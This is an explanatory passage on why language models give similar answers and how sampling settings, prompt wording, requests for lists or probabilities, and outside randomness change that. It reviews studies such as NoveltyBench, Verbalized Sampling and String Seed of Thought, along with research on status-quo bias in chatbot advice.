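At any point in a text, most of the tens of thousands of tokens a model could write next would make no sense. Each of these has a tiny probability, but there are many of them, and a higher temperature increases the probability of the least likely tokens proportionally most.

Suppose a model has written "Time is a" and gives "river" a probability of 80%, "thief" 15% and "weaver" 4%. A hundred words that make no sense there share the last 1%. At a temperature of 2, each word's new probability is proportional to the square root of its old one.

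| Setting | "river" | "thief" | "weaver" | 100 nonsense words together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 80.0% | 15.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Temperature 2 | 36.0% | 15.6% | 8.1% | 40.3% |
| Temperature 2 with min-p of 0.1 | 60.4% | 26.1% | 13.5% | 0% |

The higher temperature makes "river" much less common, but two draws in five are now nonsense. Min-p sampling is meant to prevent this. It removes every word whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely word's, then scales up the rest. With the fraction set at 0.1 and "river" at 36%, the cutoff is 3.6%. Each nonsense word has a probability of 0.4%, so all of them are removed and the two rival metaphors remain.

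The method adds less variety when the model is more certain, which is when its answers are most alike. If the software applies the temperature first, as here, the model can choose a word only if its original probability was at least a hundredth of the most likely word's. This is because a temperature of 2 changes a ratio of 1/100 to its square root, 1/10, which is the min-p cutoff. If training has pushed "river" to 99.5% and "thief" to 0.4%, min-p removes "thief" and the model writes "river" every time.

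Temperature alone can't simply reverse what training did, either. If preference tuning raised each word's probability to the fifth power, as in the earlier example for whole answers, a temperature of 5 would cancel that change, but it would also bring back all the words that training was right to suppress. In the example above, 88% of the draws would be nonsense.

Even when extra randomness produces good sentences, it often changes only the wording. The idea of a metaphor may depend on one or two words, while the rest affect the phrasing. If the model samples "wide" instead of "river" after "Time is a", it may still write "Time is a wide river". In a story, no single word contains the plot, and the model picks each later word to fit what it has already written.

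Users can't control the temperature of many commercial models. Parikh repeated his one-word test at a temperature of 0, which should make a model choose its most likely word every time. For 47 of the 105 models, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on, the answers varied about as much as before, so the setting apparently had no effect. Some of the models it did affect lost most of their originality. WizardLM-2, whose answers had varied widely, fell from 3.04 bits to 0.94, the most conventional score in that run.

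### What the failure of min-p proved

*Artificial Hivemind* tested min-p on its 100 open-ended questions, with the fraction at 0.1 and the temperature at 2. Fewer pairs of answers had a similarity above 0.9, but 61% still had a similarity above 0.8. The original version of the paper also said that min-p suits creative tasks better than questions with fixed answers, and that relying on sampling settings leaves users to find the right ones. It concluded that developers needed to preserve diversity through training, so that users would not have to do anything.

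Schaeffer and colleagues reply that this does not follow. Jiang and colleagues tried one sampling method and no prompts designed to increase variety, so their result is weak evidence about prompting. They also did not show that any change in training would reduce the similarity. Other evidence, such as the large difference between DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2, suggests that training can reduce it, but Jiang and colleagues should have tested this before recommending training as the remedy.

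Their third objection is that min-p may never have increased diversity. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) re-examined the evidence in the paper that introduced the method. The original human evaluation had left out a third of the scores collected. When Schaeffer and his co-authors reanalysed the full data, they found that min-p had no advantage over ordinary sampling in quality, diversity or the balance between the two. Schaeffer (2026) also reports on his website that min-p's apparent lead in another set of tests came from unequal tuning. When each sampling method was tested with the same number of settings, all of them performed about equally well.

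These objections refute the claim that nothing done at the time of use can help, but they give less support to changing the sampling settings. Jiang and colleagues also doubled the temperature, and most pairs of answers still scored above 0.8. This is some evidence that users can't get much variety by raising the temperature, whatever the merits of min-p.

The paper's conclusion can also be read as the weaker claim that a good remedy should work across many tasks without effort from users. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that a company can put a better prompt into its chatbot's standing instructions, so users never have to think about it. That is possible, but the company would have to limit the instruction to suitable requests, given what Jain and colleagues found about questions with only one correct answer.

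### Five ways to ask for a metaphor

Schaeffer and colleagues tested prompting directly by writing five alternatives to the plain request "Write a metaphor about" a topic. The first added the word "creative". The second asked for something original and memorable without clichés, and the third asked for inspiration from an unexpected domain. The fourth told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The fifth asked it to work out what most language models would write, then do something different.

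The researchers chose all five wordings before seeing any results. Each of 15 models answered every wording 50 times on each of 12 topics, for a total of 45,000 answers, not counting those to the plain request. They compared the wordings on three measures of diversity, within models and between them. Each alternative produced more diverse answers than the plain request in 80% to 92% of the comparisons. The poet prompt had the largest effect overall. Its answers were about a quarter shorter than the plain ones, so extra length can't explain the gain.

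The most striking figure is for effective rank, which rose from 43.7 to 120.2 under the poet prompt when the researchers pooled all the models' answers. Effective rank measures how many directions the answers' embeddings spread out in:

effective rank = exp(−Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the share of the total spread that lies along direction i. If two directions each have half the spread, the effective rank is 2. If one has 90% and the other 10%, it is about 1.4.

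Effective rank does not depend on how far apart the answers are, so halving every distance would leave it unchanged. Within models, answers about time had the highest average similarity of any topic but also the second highest effective rank. They differed only slightly from one another, but in many different ways. So a near tripling of effective rank does not mean nearly three times as many ideas.

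Average similarity shows the size of the change better. Across the pooled answers, it fell from about 0.66 to 0.56 with the poet prompt and to about 0.63 with the instruction to avoid what most models would write.

Nearly all of this gain came from variety within each model. The researchers also averaged each model's answers into a single point, representing its typical answer, and measured how far apart the 15 points were. Under four of the five wordings, the average distance was 3% to 12% smaller than under the plain request. The points spread out in more directions, but they were no further apart. Someone who uses the poet prompt can expect a wider range of metaphors from one model, but switching to another model may add little.

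### Whether the ideas were new

Richer vocabulary and sentence structure could make embeddings more varied even if the ideas stayed the same, so Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas. They had Claude Fable 5 sort samples of 100 answers per topic by main idea, and counted an idea only if at least ten of the 100 answers shared it. They did this twice, with different samples, for the plain request and two of the alternatives.

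| | Plain request | Poet prompt | "Avoid what most models would write" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common idea, as a share of all answers | 39% | 18% | 20% |
| Most common idea, as a share of answers that fitted a counted idea | 48% | 34% | 35% |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.99 | 3.97 |

The first two rows could be read as evidence that prompting works. The most common idea's share of all answers fell by about half, and its share still fell by more than a quarter when the researchers left out answers that fitted no counted idea. But the last row could be read as evidence that convergence is built into the models. The effective number of ideas rose by only about 0.65, and the change was too inconsistent across topics to rule out chance (the smallest p-value was 0.39).

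The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method can't count rare ideas. If a prompt produced 100 completely different metaphors, none would reach the minimum of ten and the count would be zero. The share of answers that fitted no counted idea rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Those answers could contain new ideas that only a few shared, or muddled metaphors that were hard to classify. Schaeffer and colleagues say their method can't distinguish between the two, and they did not measure quality.

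The experiment therefore shows that a one-sentence instruction can make a model give its favourite idea less often, but it does not show how many good alternatives replace it. Schaeffer and colleagues also cite a result from NoveltyBench, where an instruction to be novel helped only slightly. That test uses a classifier trained on human judgements to decide whether two answers are really different.

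### Stories that stay alike

Short stories allow a stricter test because r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit community for amateur fiction, has many stories that people wrote from the same prompts. D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, took 44 of these prompts and chose popular human stories of 200 to 300 words posted within 15 minutes of each other, so that the second writer was unlikely to have copied the first. Ten models then wrote two stories for each prompt.

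Judges saw a reference story and decided which of two other stories had the more similar narrative. Two people judged each of 100 such sets and agreed 86% of the time. When a model had written the reference and the choice was between a human's story and a different model's, the judges picked the model's story 91% of the time.

For the full comparison, D K and Hatzel used an automatic method that agreed with the human judges 82% of the time. It broke each story into themes, actions and outcomes and compared their embeddings. When a model had written the reference story, a human story scored as more similar to it than a model's in only 9% to 17% of comparisons. Even when a person had written the reference, another person's story scored as more similar than a model's only 31% of the time.

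That last result makes sense if the models write something like an average of the stories people write. Two random points on a circle of radius 1 are about 1.27 apart on average, but each is only 1 from the centre. In the same way, a story near the average can be closer to most human stories than those stories are to one another. This pattern was strongest in the large commercial models. The smallest models' stories still resembled one another, but they didn't resemble the human stories.

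D K and Hatzel then tried to make the stories differ. The models took turns, and each was given all the earlier stories from its group and told to write one as different from them as possible. Each model's two stories became less alike, but the models' stories were still much more similar to one another than to human stories.

They tested the sampling settings only on three versions of one small model, OLMo 3 7B, saved after different stages of post-training. Top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely words up to a chosen total probability, made no consistent difference. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 helped only the version that had not yet had preference tuning. At 0.2, this version's second story was closer to its first than other stories were 99% of the time, and at 1.0 this fell to 77%. The two later versions hardly changed. That fits the earlier account of preference tuning,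 in which the model's favourite becomes so much more likely than the alternatives that ordinary randomness can't overcome the difference. They didn't test temperatures above 1, so the results don't show what higher temperatures would do.

The negative result for prompting also has limits. D K and Hatzel judged these stories with a small model trained to imitate such judgements, and it agreed with people only 77% of the time. Their test also measures only relative similarity. If a prompt made all the models' stories less alike, but they still shared a manner that human writers lack, the test would still rate them as more similar to each other than to human stories, and the improvement would hardly show.

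The metaphor and story results can both be true, because one experiment compared the models with their own earlier answers and the other compared them with people. Wenger and Kenett's results fit both. Their strongest instruction to be original made the uses that models suggested for objects more varied, but it closed only about 40% of the gap with people.

### The same second choice

Telling a model to avoid the obvious answer makes answers more varied across a group only if the remaining answers are spread out, and they often are not. In the one-word test, most models named ketchup as a condiment, and Parikh found that 91% of the other answers were mustard. Nikola Tesla made up 95% of the inventors named other than Thomas Edison, and broccoli made up 83% of the vegetables other than carrots.

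If an instruction simply rules out the favourite, the probability of each other answer y becomes

q(y) = p(y) / (1 − p(favourite))

Ruling out the most common answer raises the probability of every remaining answer by the same factor, so their order stays the same. Suppose models say "ketchup" 90% of the time, "mustard" 9% and everything else 1%. Without ketchup, mustard becomes the new default, with 90% of the answers.

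The sharpening described earlier helps explain why the second answer is so far ahead of the third. Suppose three equally good answers start with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and tuning raises each probability to the fifth power. If a user then rules out the first answer, the second gets 88% of the remaining probability and the third gets 12%. Without tuning, the split would have been 60% to 40%.

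Asking a model to guess what other models would write and then avoid it has the same weakness. If the models make the same guess and rank the alternatives in a similar order, they will all switch to the same answer, as the models in Collier's test did.

In his main test, Parikh didn't tell the models to avoid anything, so the 91% figure doesn't show how well such an instruction works. He did try one when he asked 44 models to "name an unusual fruit". They named 12 different fruits, compared with 4 for the ordinary question, but 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan.

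Asking for an unusual fruit still makes the answers more varied. Based on the shares in the main test, two randomly chosen answers to the ordinary question would match about 70% of the time, mostly because both would be "apple". With the word "unusual" added, they would match a little under a third of the time. Adding the word helps one person get an answer other than apple, but if everybody adds it, durian becomes the most common answer.

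Users also control only part of the text that a model reads. A chatbot's software puts each question into a chat format, with markers that show who is speaking. This format can also narrow the range of answers, as the cheerful chatbot phrase did for a base model's metaphors in the experiment by Fortier and colleagues. Rewording a question in a chat app doesn't change the format. Using a base model instead is rarely practical. D K and Hatzel, for example, had to leave one out of their study because it couldn't write coherent stories.

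### When the wording changes the verdict

Some changes in wording greatly change a model's advice without making it more varied. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes an experiment by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović at the University of Waterloo. In one example, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should have to pause during bird migration, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. The chatbot advises against it, but when the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

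The researchers built 24 such scenarios from four topics, three roles for the user and two phrasings. In each scenario, they set the size of the trade-off at every whole percentage from 1 to 100, and at each percentage they described the plan once as new and once as existing. That made 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots. A separate AI model classified the answers, and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand.

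On average, the chatbots recommended going ahead with about 70% of the existing plans and 34% of the new ones. If a chatbot accepted every cost up to some limit and rejected anything higher, that limit would be 34% for a new plan and 70% for the same plan once it was in place. Real answers probably don't follow such a clean rule, but it gives an idea of how much the description mattered.

DeWeerdt (2026), in *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action*, reports that the models were 7.5 times more likely to recommend staying the course. That overstates the effect, because 7.5 is an odds ratio and the probability only about doubled. The overall percentages give an odds ratio of about 4.5. The published figure may be higher because it compares answers within each scenario, which often gives a larger ratio than pooling them all.

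Some preference for an existing policy is reasonable, because repealing it can be expensive, people may have made plans around it, and its survival may be a sign that it works. The experiment can't show how large this preference should be, but such a large one is hard to justify when the prompt mentions none of these reasons.

The effect was also similar across chatbots. Differences between the six accounted for only 6.2% of the variation in the answers, and two newer models leaned the same way. People who describe a plan in the same way will therefore tend to get the same verdict, even from different companies' models, and rewording the question changes which verdict they tend to get.

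The study found no strong sign of the lean in advice about recipes or home heating. Chatbots were more likely to recommend an electric car to someone whose old car was electric, but the researchers call that result tentative.

Part of the effect may come from how the question is worded. In the wind turbine example, a chatbot that said "no" to everything would reject the new pause and also refuse to repeal the existing one. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found evidence of this habit in moral dilemmas. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, models tended to answer "no" even when the question was logically equivalent to one where "yes" was the better answer, so rephrasing could reverse their recommendation. People did not show this pattern. Such rewording gives no reason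 to change the advice, whereas the existence of a policy can.

In the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), Wynes suggests asking a chatbot to make the case for doing something new. This should bring out arguments the user would otherwise miss, though a case made on request is not a recommendation. A user can test whether the recommendation depends on the wording by asking in one conversation whether to keep a policy and in another whether to repeal it. If the chatbot says "no" to both, it has contradicted itself, and its answers are better evidence of its habits than of the policy's merits.

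## Asking for several answers, and supplying randomness from outside

A writer who asks for a bakery name in ten separate conversations gets ten draws from the same probabilities, because nothing carries over between conversations. If the writer asks for ten names in one conversation, each name becomes part of the text the model uses to write the next, so the model can avoid repeating names.

The difference can be large. Take the earlier example of a model that names ketchup 90% of the time, mustard 9% and a third condiment 1%. The chance that an answer with probability p never appears in n separate requests is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected number of different answers is

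Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

In ten separate requests for one condiment, ketchup is almost certain to appear, mustard has a 61% chance and the third condiment has a 10% chance, so the ten requests produce 1.7 different answers on average. A single request for ten condiments should produce ten if the model follows the instruction.

### Lists, repeated requests and stated probabilities

The simplest way to get several answers is to ask for a list in one reply, as in "Suggest five names for a bakery." A person can also ask for one name and then write "Suggest a different one" in the same conversation, as often as needed. This takes longer, but each answer can be as detailed as a normal reply, which matters for a story or a plan.

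In verbalized sampling, the user also asks for the probability of each answer, as in "Suggest five names for a bakery and give the probability of each", and then uses those probabilities to draw one at random. If the model gives its five names probabilities of 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.10, the user can get a random number from 1 to 100 from a website and take the first name for 1 to 40, the second for 41 to 65, and so on. To get more unusual answers, the user can ask only for those with a probability below 0.10.

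The random draw matters most when many people use the same method. A model may give everyone nearly the same list, and if they all take the first item, they will again have the same name.

### What repeated requests recover

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models repeat themselves and how much asking again helps. The test has 1,100 requests that each have many good answers. The researchers wrote or chose 100 of these requests and took the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. Two answers count as different only if someone who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new character names does not count as different. A classifier trained on 1,000 labelled pairs of answers applies this rule, and it agreed with people on 79% of 100 further pairs.

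The researchers sent each request ten times, separately, to 20 models. GPT-4o gave an average of 2.9 different answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8. Some small models gave more, up to 6.7 for Llama 3.2 1B. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five answers that the paper prints. Eight of the researchers answered the same question, and each named a different car.

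Variety is of little use if the answers are bad, so a second score combines novelty with quality. It assumes that a user who has read one answer goes on to the next with probability p = 0.8:

utility = (1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ nᵢ uᵢ

Here k is the number of answers, uᵢ is the quality of answer i on a scale from 1 to 10, and nᵢ is 1 if the answer is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. Ten copies of a quality-8 answer score 1.8, while ten different quality-5 answers score 5. Llama 3.2 1B scored 2.8, below GPT-4o's 3.3, so its extra variety did not make it more useful.

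The researchers then tried to get more variety from three large models, collecting eight answers to each of the 100 curated requests. Paraphrasing the request and adding the instruction to be novel mentioned earlier each helped only a little. Asking again while showing the model its earlier answers worked much better, and made all three models' answers roughly as varied as the eight researchers' answers.

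That comparison favors the models, because they were told to give a different answer each time. The eight people each gave one answer, apparently without trying to differ, and two of them named the same mathematician. One person asked for eight different answers would presumably also give more varied answers than eight people answering separately. The result shows that models can produce many good answers that they rarely give first, but their first answers remain as uniform as before.

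### The cost of a long list

Longer lists contain more distinct answers, but of lower quality. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 answers per request from each of 18 open models, using prompts that asked for one answer at a time, two at a time, or all possible answers. The table shows the results for a model picked at random on NoveltyBench's real user requests.

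| Prompt | Different answers out of 50 | Average quality (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 13.7 | 4.9 |
| Two different answers | 18.3 | 4.5 |
| All possible answers | 27.8 | 3.7 |

On the curated requests, answers to the third prompt were about two-thirds shorter than answers to the first. Quality scores also tended to fall towards the end of a list. The scores come from a model trained to predict people's preferences, and such models can favour length, so part of the drop may only reflect shorter answers. Short answers are fine when the request is for a bakery name, but for a business plan it may be better to ask for a list of one-line ideas and then have the model develop one.

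### Whether the probabilities help

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), who introduced verbalized sampling in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that asking for probabilities adds something a plain list lacks. Their argument builds on typicality bias. If training has made a model give the most typical reply to any prompt, asking for a joke will produce one stock joke. Asking for five jokes will produce a typical list, with no indication of which jokes are more common. Asking for jokes with their probabilities will produce a typical description of a distribution, which may resemble the one the model learned in pretraining.

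They tested this on poems, stories and jokes, using 100 prompts for each and models that included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. Every method produced 30 answers per prompt. Lists and verbalized sampling did this with six requests for five answers each. Verbalized sampling produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from requests for a single answer, measured by embedding distance.

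This widely quoted gain is measured against single requests, not against a plain list. The paper's human ratings allow both comparisons. People rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | Single requests | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The plain list accounts for nearly all the improvement with jokes, about a third with poems, and almost none with stories. The probabilities therefore seem to help with poems and stories, although the ratings cover only ten topics per task.

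The embedding measure can also overstate how much a group of users benefits. Suppose a model returned the same five jokes to all six requests. Only 75 of the 435 pairs among the thirty answers would match, so the set would look varied even though every user received the same five jokes.

In a more practical test, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 maths questions by each method. They trained small models on the questions, with solutions written by another model, and then gave the small models three maths tests. Average accuracy was 30.6% with questions from single requests, 34.3% with questions from lists and 36.1% with questions from verbalized sampling. Listing again accounted for most of the gain, about two-thirds.

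They also checked whether the method lowered quality. A language model acting as judge rated the poems from verbalized sampling about as highly as those from other methods. Smaller models lost some quality when they had to write several answers at once, with or without probabilities. Larger models lost less quality and gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as the smaller ones.

The most relevant result for the dispute about retraining comes from the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3. After preference tuning, its poems had 24% of the base model's diversity with single requests and 67% with verbalized sampling. A different prompt could therefore recover much of the variety that seemed to have disappeared in training.

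Liu and colleagues found that asking for probabilities had no advantage over asking for a plain list. They measured coverage, the total quality of all the different answers divided by the highest possible total. On NoveltyBench's curated requests with 50 answers, GPT-4o covered 11.0% when asked to list all the answers it could and 8.7% when the same prompt also asked for probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 10.0% and 9.2%. With the original paper's wording, GPT-4o covered 7.3%, the same as with a matching prompt that left out the probabilities.

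These results come from only two models, one of them small, so they could fit the claim that stronger models benefit more. The two papers also measured different things. Both give good support for asking for several answers in one conversation, but the extra benefit of asking for probabilities depends on the task and perhaps on the model.

### What the probabilities correspond to

The model writes these probabilities as text, and they may not match how often it would give each answer if asked separately. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, averaged ten replies, and compared the result with how often each state appears in RedPajama, an open collection of pretraining text. The KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match, was 0.12. The probabilities can therefore reflect how often people write about each state, but that doesn't make them a guide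 to where someone should live.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to estimate how Americans had answered 100 survey questions, each with five options. On average, 22% of the probability in its estimates would have had to move to other options to match the survey. When they had the model play 100 individual respondents and counted the answers, that figure was 46%.

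The model's estimates therefore contained information about public opinion, though more than a fifth of the probability was misplaced. Nobody has a comparable record for jokes or business ideas, so a stated probability of 0.08 for one of those is best read as roughly "unusual".

### Asking for the difference that matters

A request for "different" answers doesn't specify what should differ. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Output Homogenization is Task Dependent*, used their eight task categories to make the instruction more specific. The model first sorts the request into a category, then receives an instruction written for that category. For a maths problem, the follow-up is "Can you solve the problem using a different strategy?", with a reminder that only one answer is correct. For fiction, the instruction is to change elements such as tone, genre and point of view.

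They tried this on 300 prompts with GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, collecting five answers to each prompt both in a single request and through repeated requests. They compared each method with a version that asked for variety in general terms.

- On questions with one correct answer, the specific instruction kept GPT-4o to one answer, avoiding the extra answers that general requests produced.
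- On questions with several correct answers, and on random choices such as a die roll, both kinds of instruction produced nearly five different answers out of five.
- On maths problems, the specific instruction produced two or three different strategies. General requests did little.
- On encyclopedia questions, fiction and advice, the specific instruction produced significantly more variety in all three models.

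The same three models judged which answers were different. On a sample of 225 pairs, their judgments matched the human labels 79% of the time, about as often as the two human readers agreed with each other (80%).

Jain and colleagues also argue that the trade-off between variety and quality comes largely from poor measures. When they plotted differences in vocabulary against a general quality score, more diverse answers scored much lower. When they counted meaningful differences and had language models grade each answer against a checklist for that prompt, the drop in quality nearly vanished. However, they changed both measures at once, and a five-point checklist score may miss small losses. Their accuracy results are firmer evidence. On a set of short factual questions, all three models were more accurate with the specific instruction than with ordinary sampling at different temperatures.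 On maths problems, two of them were more accurate and GPT-4o did about as well.

Like the taxonomy, the method does not depend on who is asking, so two people who want career advice can get the same range of viewpoints.

### Why models need help to choose at random

Models do badly when told to pick one of their options at random. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and 78% of the answers were 42. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of its answers. Asked for a number from 1 to 10, it picked 7 in 97% of its answers, and asked to flip a coin, it answered heads 85% of the time. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) had already found that chat models put too much probability on a few numbers.

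A higher temperature can't correct this. On some tasks where the model was told how often to give each option, the raw scores of its top two choices differed by 14. A 70/30 split would then require a temperature τ of about 17, since 14/τ must equal ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, but OpenAI's software allows no more than 2.

Telling GPT-4o to follow a step-by-step procedure for drawing at random didn't help much either. The procedure begins with a random number, and the model's random numbers are already skewed.

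Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, get around this with a prompt that tells the model to write a random string of characters and then use it to make its choice. The models often add up the characters' numerical codes, divide the sum by the number of options and use the remainder. For the string "k7Q", the codes are 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. With five options numbered from 0 to 4, the remainder is 3, so the model picks option 3.

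This works even if the characters are not very random, because adding them up cancels much of the bias. Suppose the model is flipping a coin and 75% of its characters have odd codes. If it used one character, it would get "odd" 75% of the time. The sum of two characters is even if both are odd or both are even, which happens with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. For n characters, the distance from an even chance is

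½ × (2 × 0.25)ⁿ

With ten characters, the distance is 0.0005. The calculation assumes that the characters are independent, which is only roughly true of a model's text. Misaki and Akiba also prove a weaker guarantee that allows for some dependence.

The tests covered five models and five tasks, such as flipping a fair coin and choosing among nine words with unequal probabilities. In 24 of the 25 combinations of model and task, the method brought the results closer to the target than simply asking for a random choice did, cutting the error by 51% to 99%. The exception was a fair coin flip that the model already did well. With the method, two models that write long reasoning came close to matching a computer's random number generator. Small models sometimes got the arithmetic wrong, and a model that used only the first character of its string could remain biased.

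For open-ended requests, the prompt asks the model to use the string to produce one diverse answer. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes listed options and picked one. In creative tasks, it more often made a template and used parts of the string to fill in the details. The table shows its results on NoveltyBench's curated requests, with eight separate answers to each.

| Method | Different answers, all requests | Utility, all requests | Different answers, opinions | Utility, opinions |
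|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request for variety, temperature 0.6 | 4.70 | 5.17 | 4.35 | 4.08 |
| The same at temperature 1.0 | 5.57 | 6.03 | 5.04 | 4.92 |
| String seed, temperature 0.6 | 6.19 | 5.92 | 5.87 | 4.35 |

The string gave the most variety, but raising the temperature to 1.0 gave slightly higher utility overall and clearly higher utility on opinions, where users have the most reason to care which answer they get.

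### Random words and numbers in the prompt

Randomness can also come from outside the model. A user can number the items on a list and roll a die, or a company's software can add a random number or word to each prompt. When Misaki and Akiba gave DeepSeek-R1 a new random string with each request, its choices came closer to the target probabilities. When those probabilities were unequal, though, the model did better with strings it wrote itself. They suggest that the model writes strings it can use more easily.

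Jang and colleagues added randomness by shuffling the options and varying the wording each time a simulated respondent answered a survey question. This cut the error by 21%, much less than asking the model to describe the whole distribution did.

The kind of seed matters when the model has no list to choose from. Ben Smith sent Claude 37,500 requests for a name and found that random words in the prompt worked better than random noise, probably because a word such as "harbour" has associations that can lead to a name or an idea. A string such as "x9$Tq" has few associations, so it may have little effect unless the prompt also explains how to turn it into a choice.

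### A hundred requests for a business idea

Suppose 100 people separately ask a chatbot for a business idea, and it suggests a meal-planning app 60% of the time, online tutoring 25% and a second-hand clothes shop 15%. About 60 of them would get the meal-planning idea, and some might compete for the same customers.

Now suppose the chatbot's software has a list of 20 ideas that the model wrote earlier, and picks one at random for each person. About five people get each idea, and the chance that any two people get the same one falls from about 45% to 5%. A random word in each prompt could spread the ideas further, because it does not limit them to a fixed list. "Harbour" might lead to a boat-cleaning service and "violin" to instrument rental.

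The random number is unrelated to anyone's savings, skills or location. In the entropy identity, the variety of the answers rises from 1.4 bits to 4.3, but responsiveness stays at zero. As in the earlier example of strategy advice, the answers can even fit people worse if the model's most common answer suits more people than the average idea on the list.

Showing each person several ideas helps more, because people can use what they know about themselves to choose. If four of the 20 ideas suit a particular person, the chance that five drawn at random include at least one of them is

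1 − (16/20 × 15/19 × 14/18 × 13/17 × 12/16) = 0.72

About 72 of the 100 people would then see an idea that suited them, but they would still have to recognise it. That is easier when choosing a business to run than when choosing an investment portfolio.

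## Adding facts, documents and examples to the prompt

To suggest ideas that suit a particular person, the model needs information about that person's situation, which a random number doesn't provide. Some added text should determine the answer, such as the fact that a company has only six weeks of cash left. Other text gives general background, such as a description of the company as a start-up. Chatbot software can add documents from the web, and users can add material unrelated to the question. A long conversation also adds the model's own earlier answers, including its mistakes. These additions have very different effects, and some make the answers more alike.

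### When added text outweighs the default

Any text in the prompt can change the probabilities that the model computes. The most likely answer changes only if the text favours another answer strongly enough to overcome the model's starting preference. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, describe the effect on the odds between two answers like this:

ln(final odds) = w × ln(starting odds) + t

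Here t is the push from the added text, and w is the weight the model gives to its starting preference. When w = 1, this is Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence.

Suppose a model's advice to a company is either "differentiate" or "compete on cost", and the user adds a fact that favours competing on cost. The table shows how often the advice would still be "differentiate" if the model followed Bayes' rule.

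| "Differentiate" before the fact | After a fact worth 5 to 1 | After a fact worth 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 23% | 7% |
| 90% | 64% | 31% |
| 99% | 95% | 83% |

A model that starts at 99% gives nearly the same advice even after strong evidence, so a user could conclude that it ignored the evidence. Hallak, Ziser and Chechik found in *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) that details can have this kind of hidden effect. For each of 156 Reddit users, they compared the cars that a Llama model listed with a car that commenters had mentioned. The model left that car out 69 times, but in 28 of those cases the details in the user's request had made the model more likely to name it, though not by enough to get it onto the list.

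Examples in a prompt also add evidence. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models their effect with the same rule but assumes, in line with earlier measurements, that the total evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. Ten examples therefore have less than ten times the effect of one.

Kawada and Kellis measured w in tests where the added text proposed an answer, such as a calculator reporting 137 for 4 × 28 + 15 (the correct answer is 127). In arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65 for all nine models tested. At w = 0.4, a starting preference of 9 to 1 counts as only 2.4 to 1, so a suggested answer can overturn it too easily. Suggestions that a model already considered likely were the most persuasive. These tests used reasoning and science problems, and the weights may differ for facts about a person or company.

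### Facts that should settle the question

In February 2026, a question spread on social media: if the car wash is 50 metres away, should you walk or drive there to wash your car? All four chatbots in the original post recommended walking, although the car has to be there. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes such answers to salience bias, in which models respond to the stated distance and overlook the unstated need to bring the car.

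In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven open models preferred walking or driving to a car wash and to a coffee shop, at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Distance should be irrelevant for the car wash, because the car has to be there. Yet six of the models preferred walking at short distances and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The need to bring the car lowered each model's preference for walking by roughly the same amount at every distance.

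For a broader test, the researchers built 100 pairs of everyday scenarios that differ by only a word or two. In one pair, for example, the first version involves a couch, which is too heavy to carry, and the second involves a lamp. Human raters confirmed that each edit reversed the better choice. Ten models answered each version seven times, choosing between two options. The table shows how often some of the models chose the more demanding option, such as driving.

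| | When a fact required it | When nothing required it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

A model that ignored the edited fact would have a difference of zero, so all of these models used it to some extent. The best did about as well as people, although the human figures are higher than they would otherwise be because Li and colleagues kept only the scenarios on which raters agreed. This is good evidence that models' advice depends on the facts they are given, at least for simple choices between two options.

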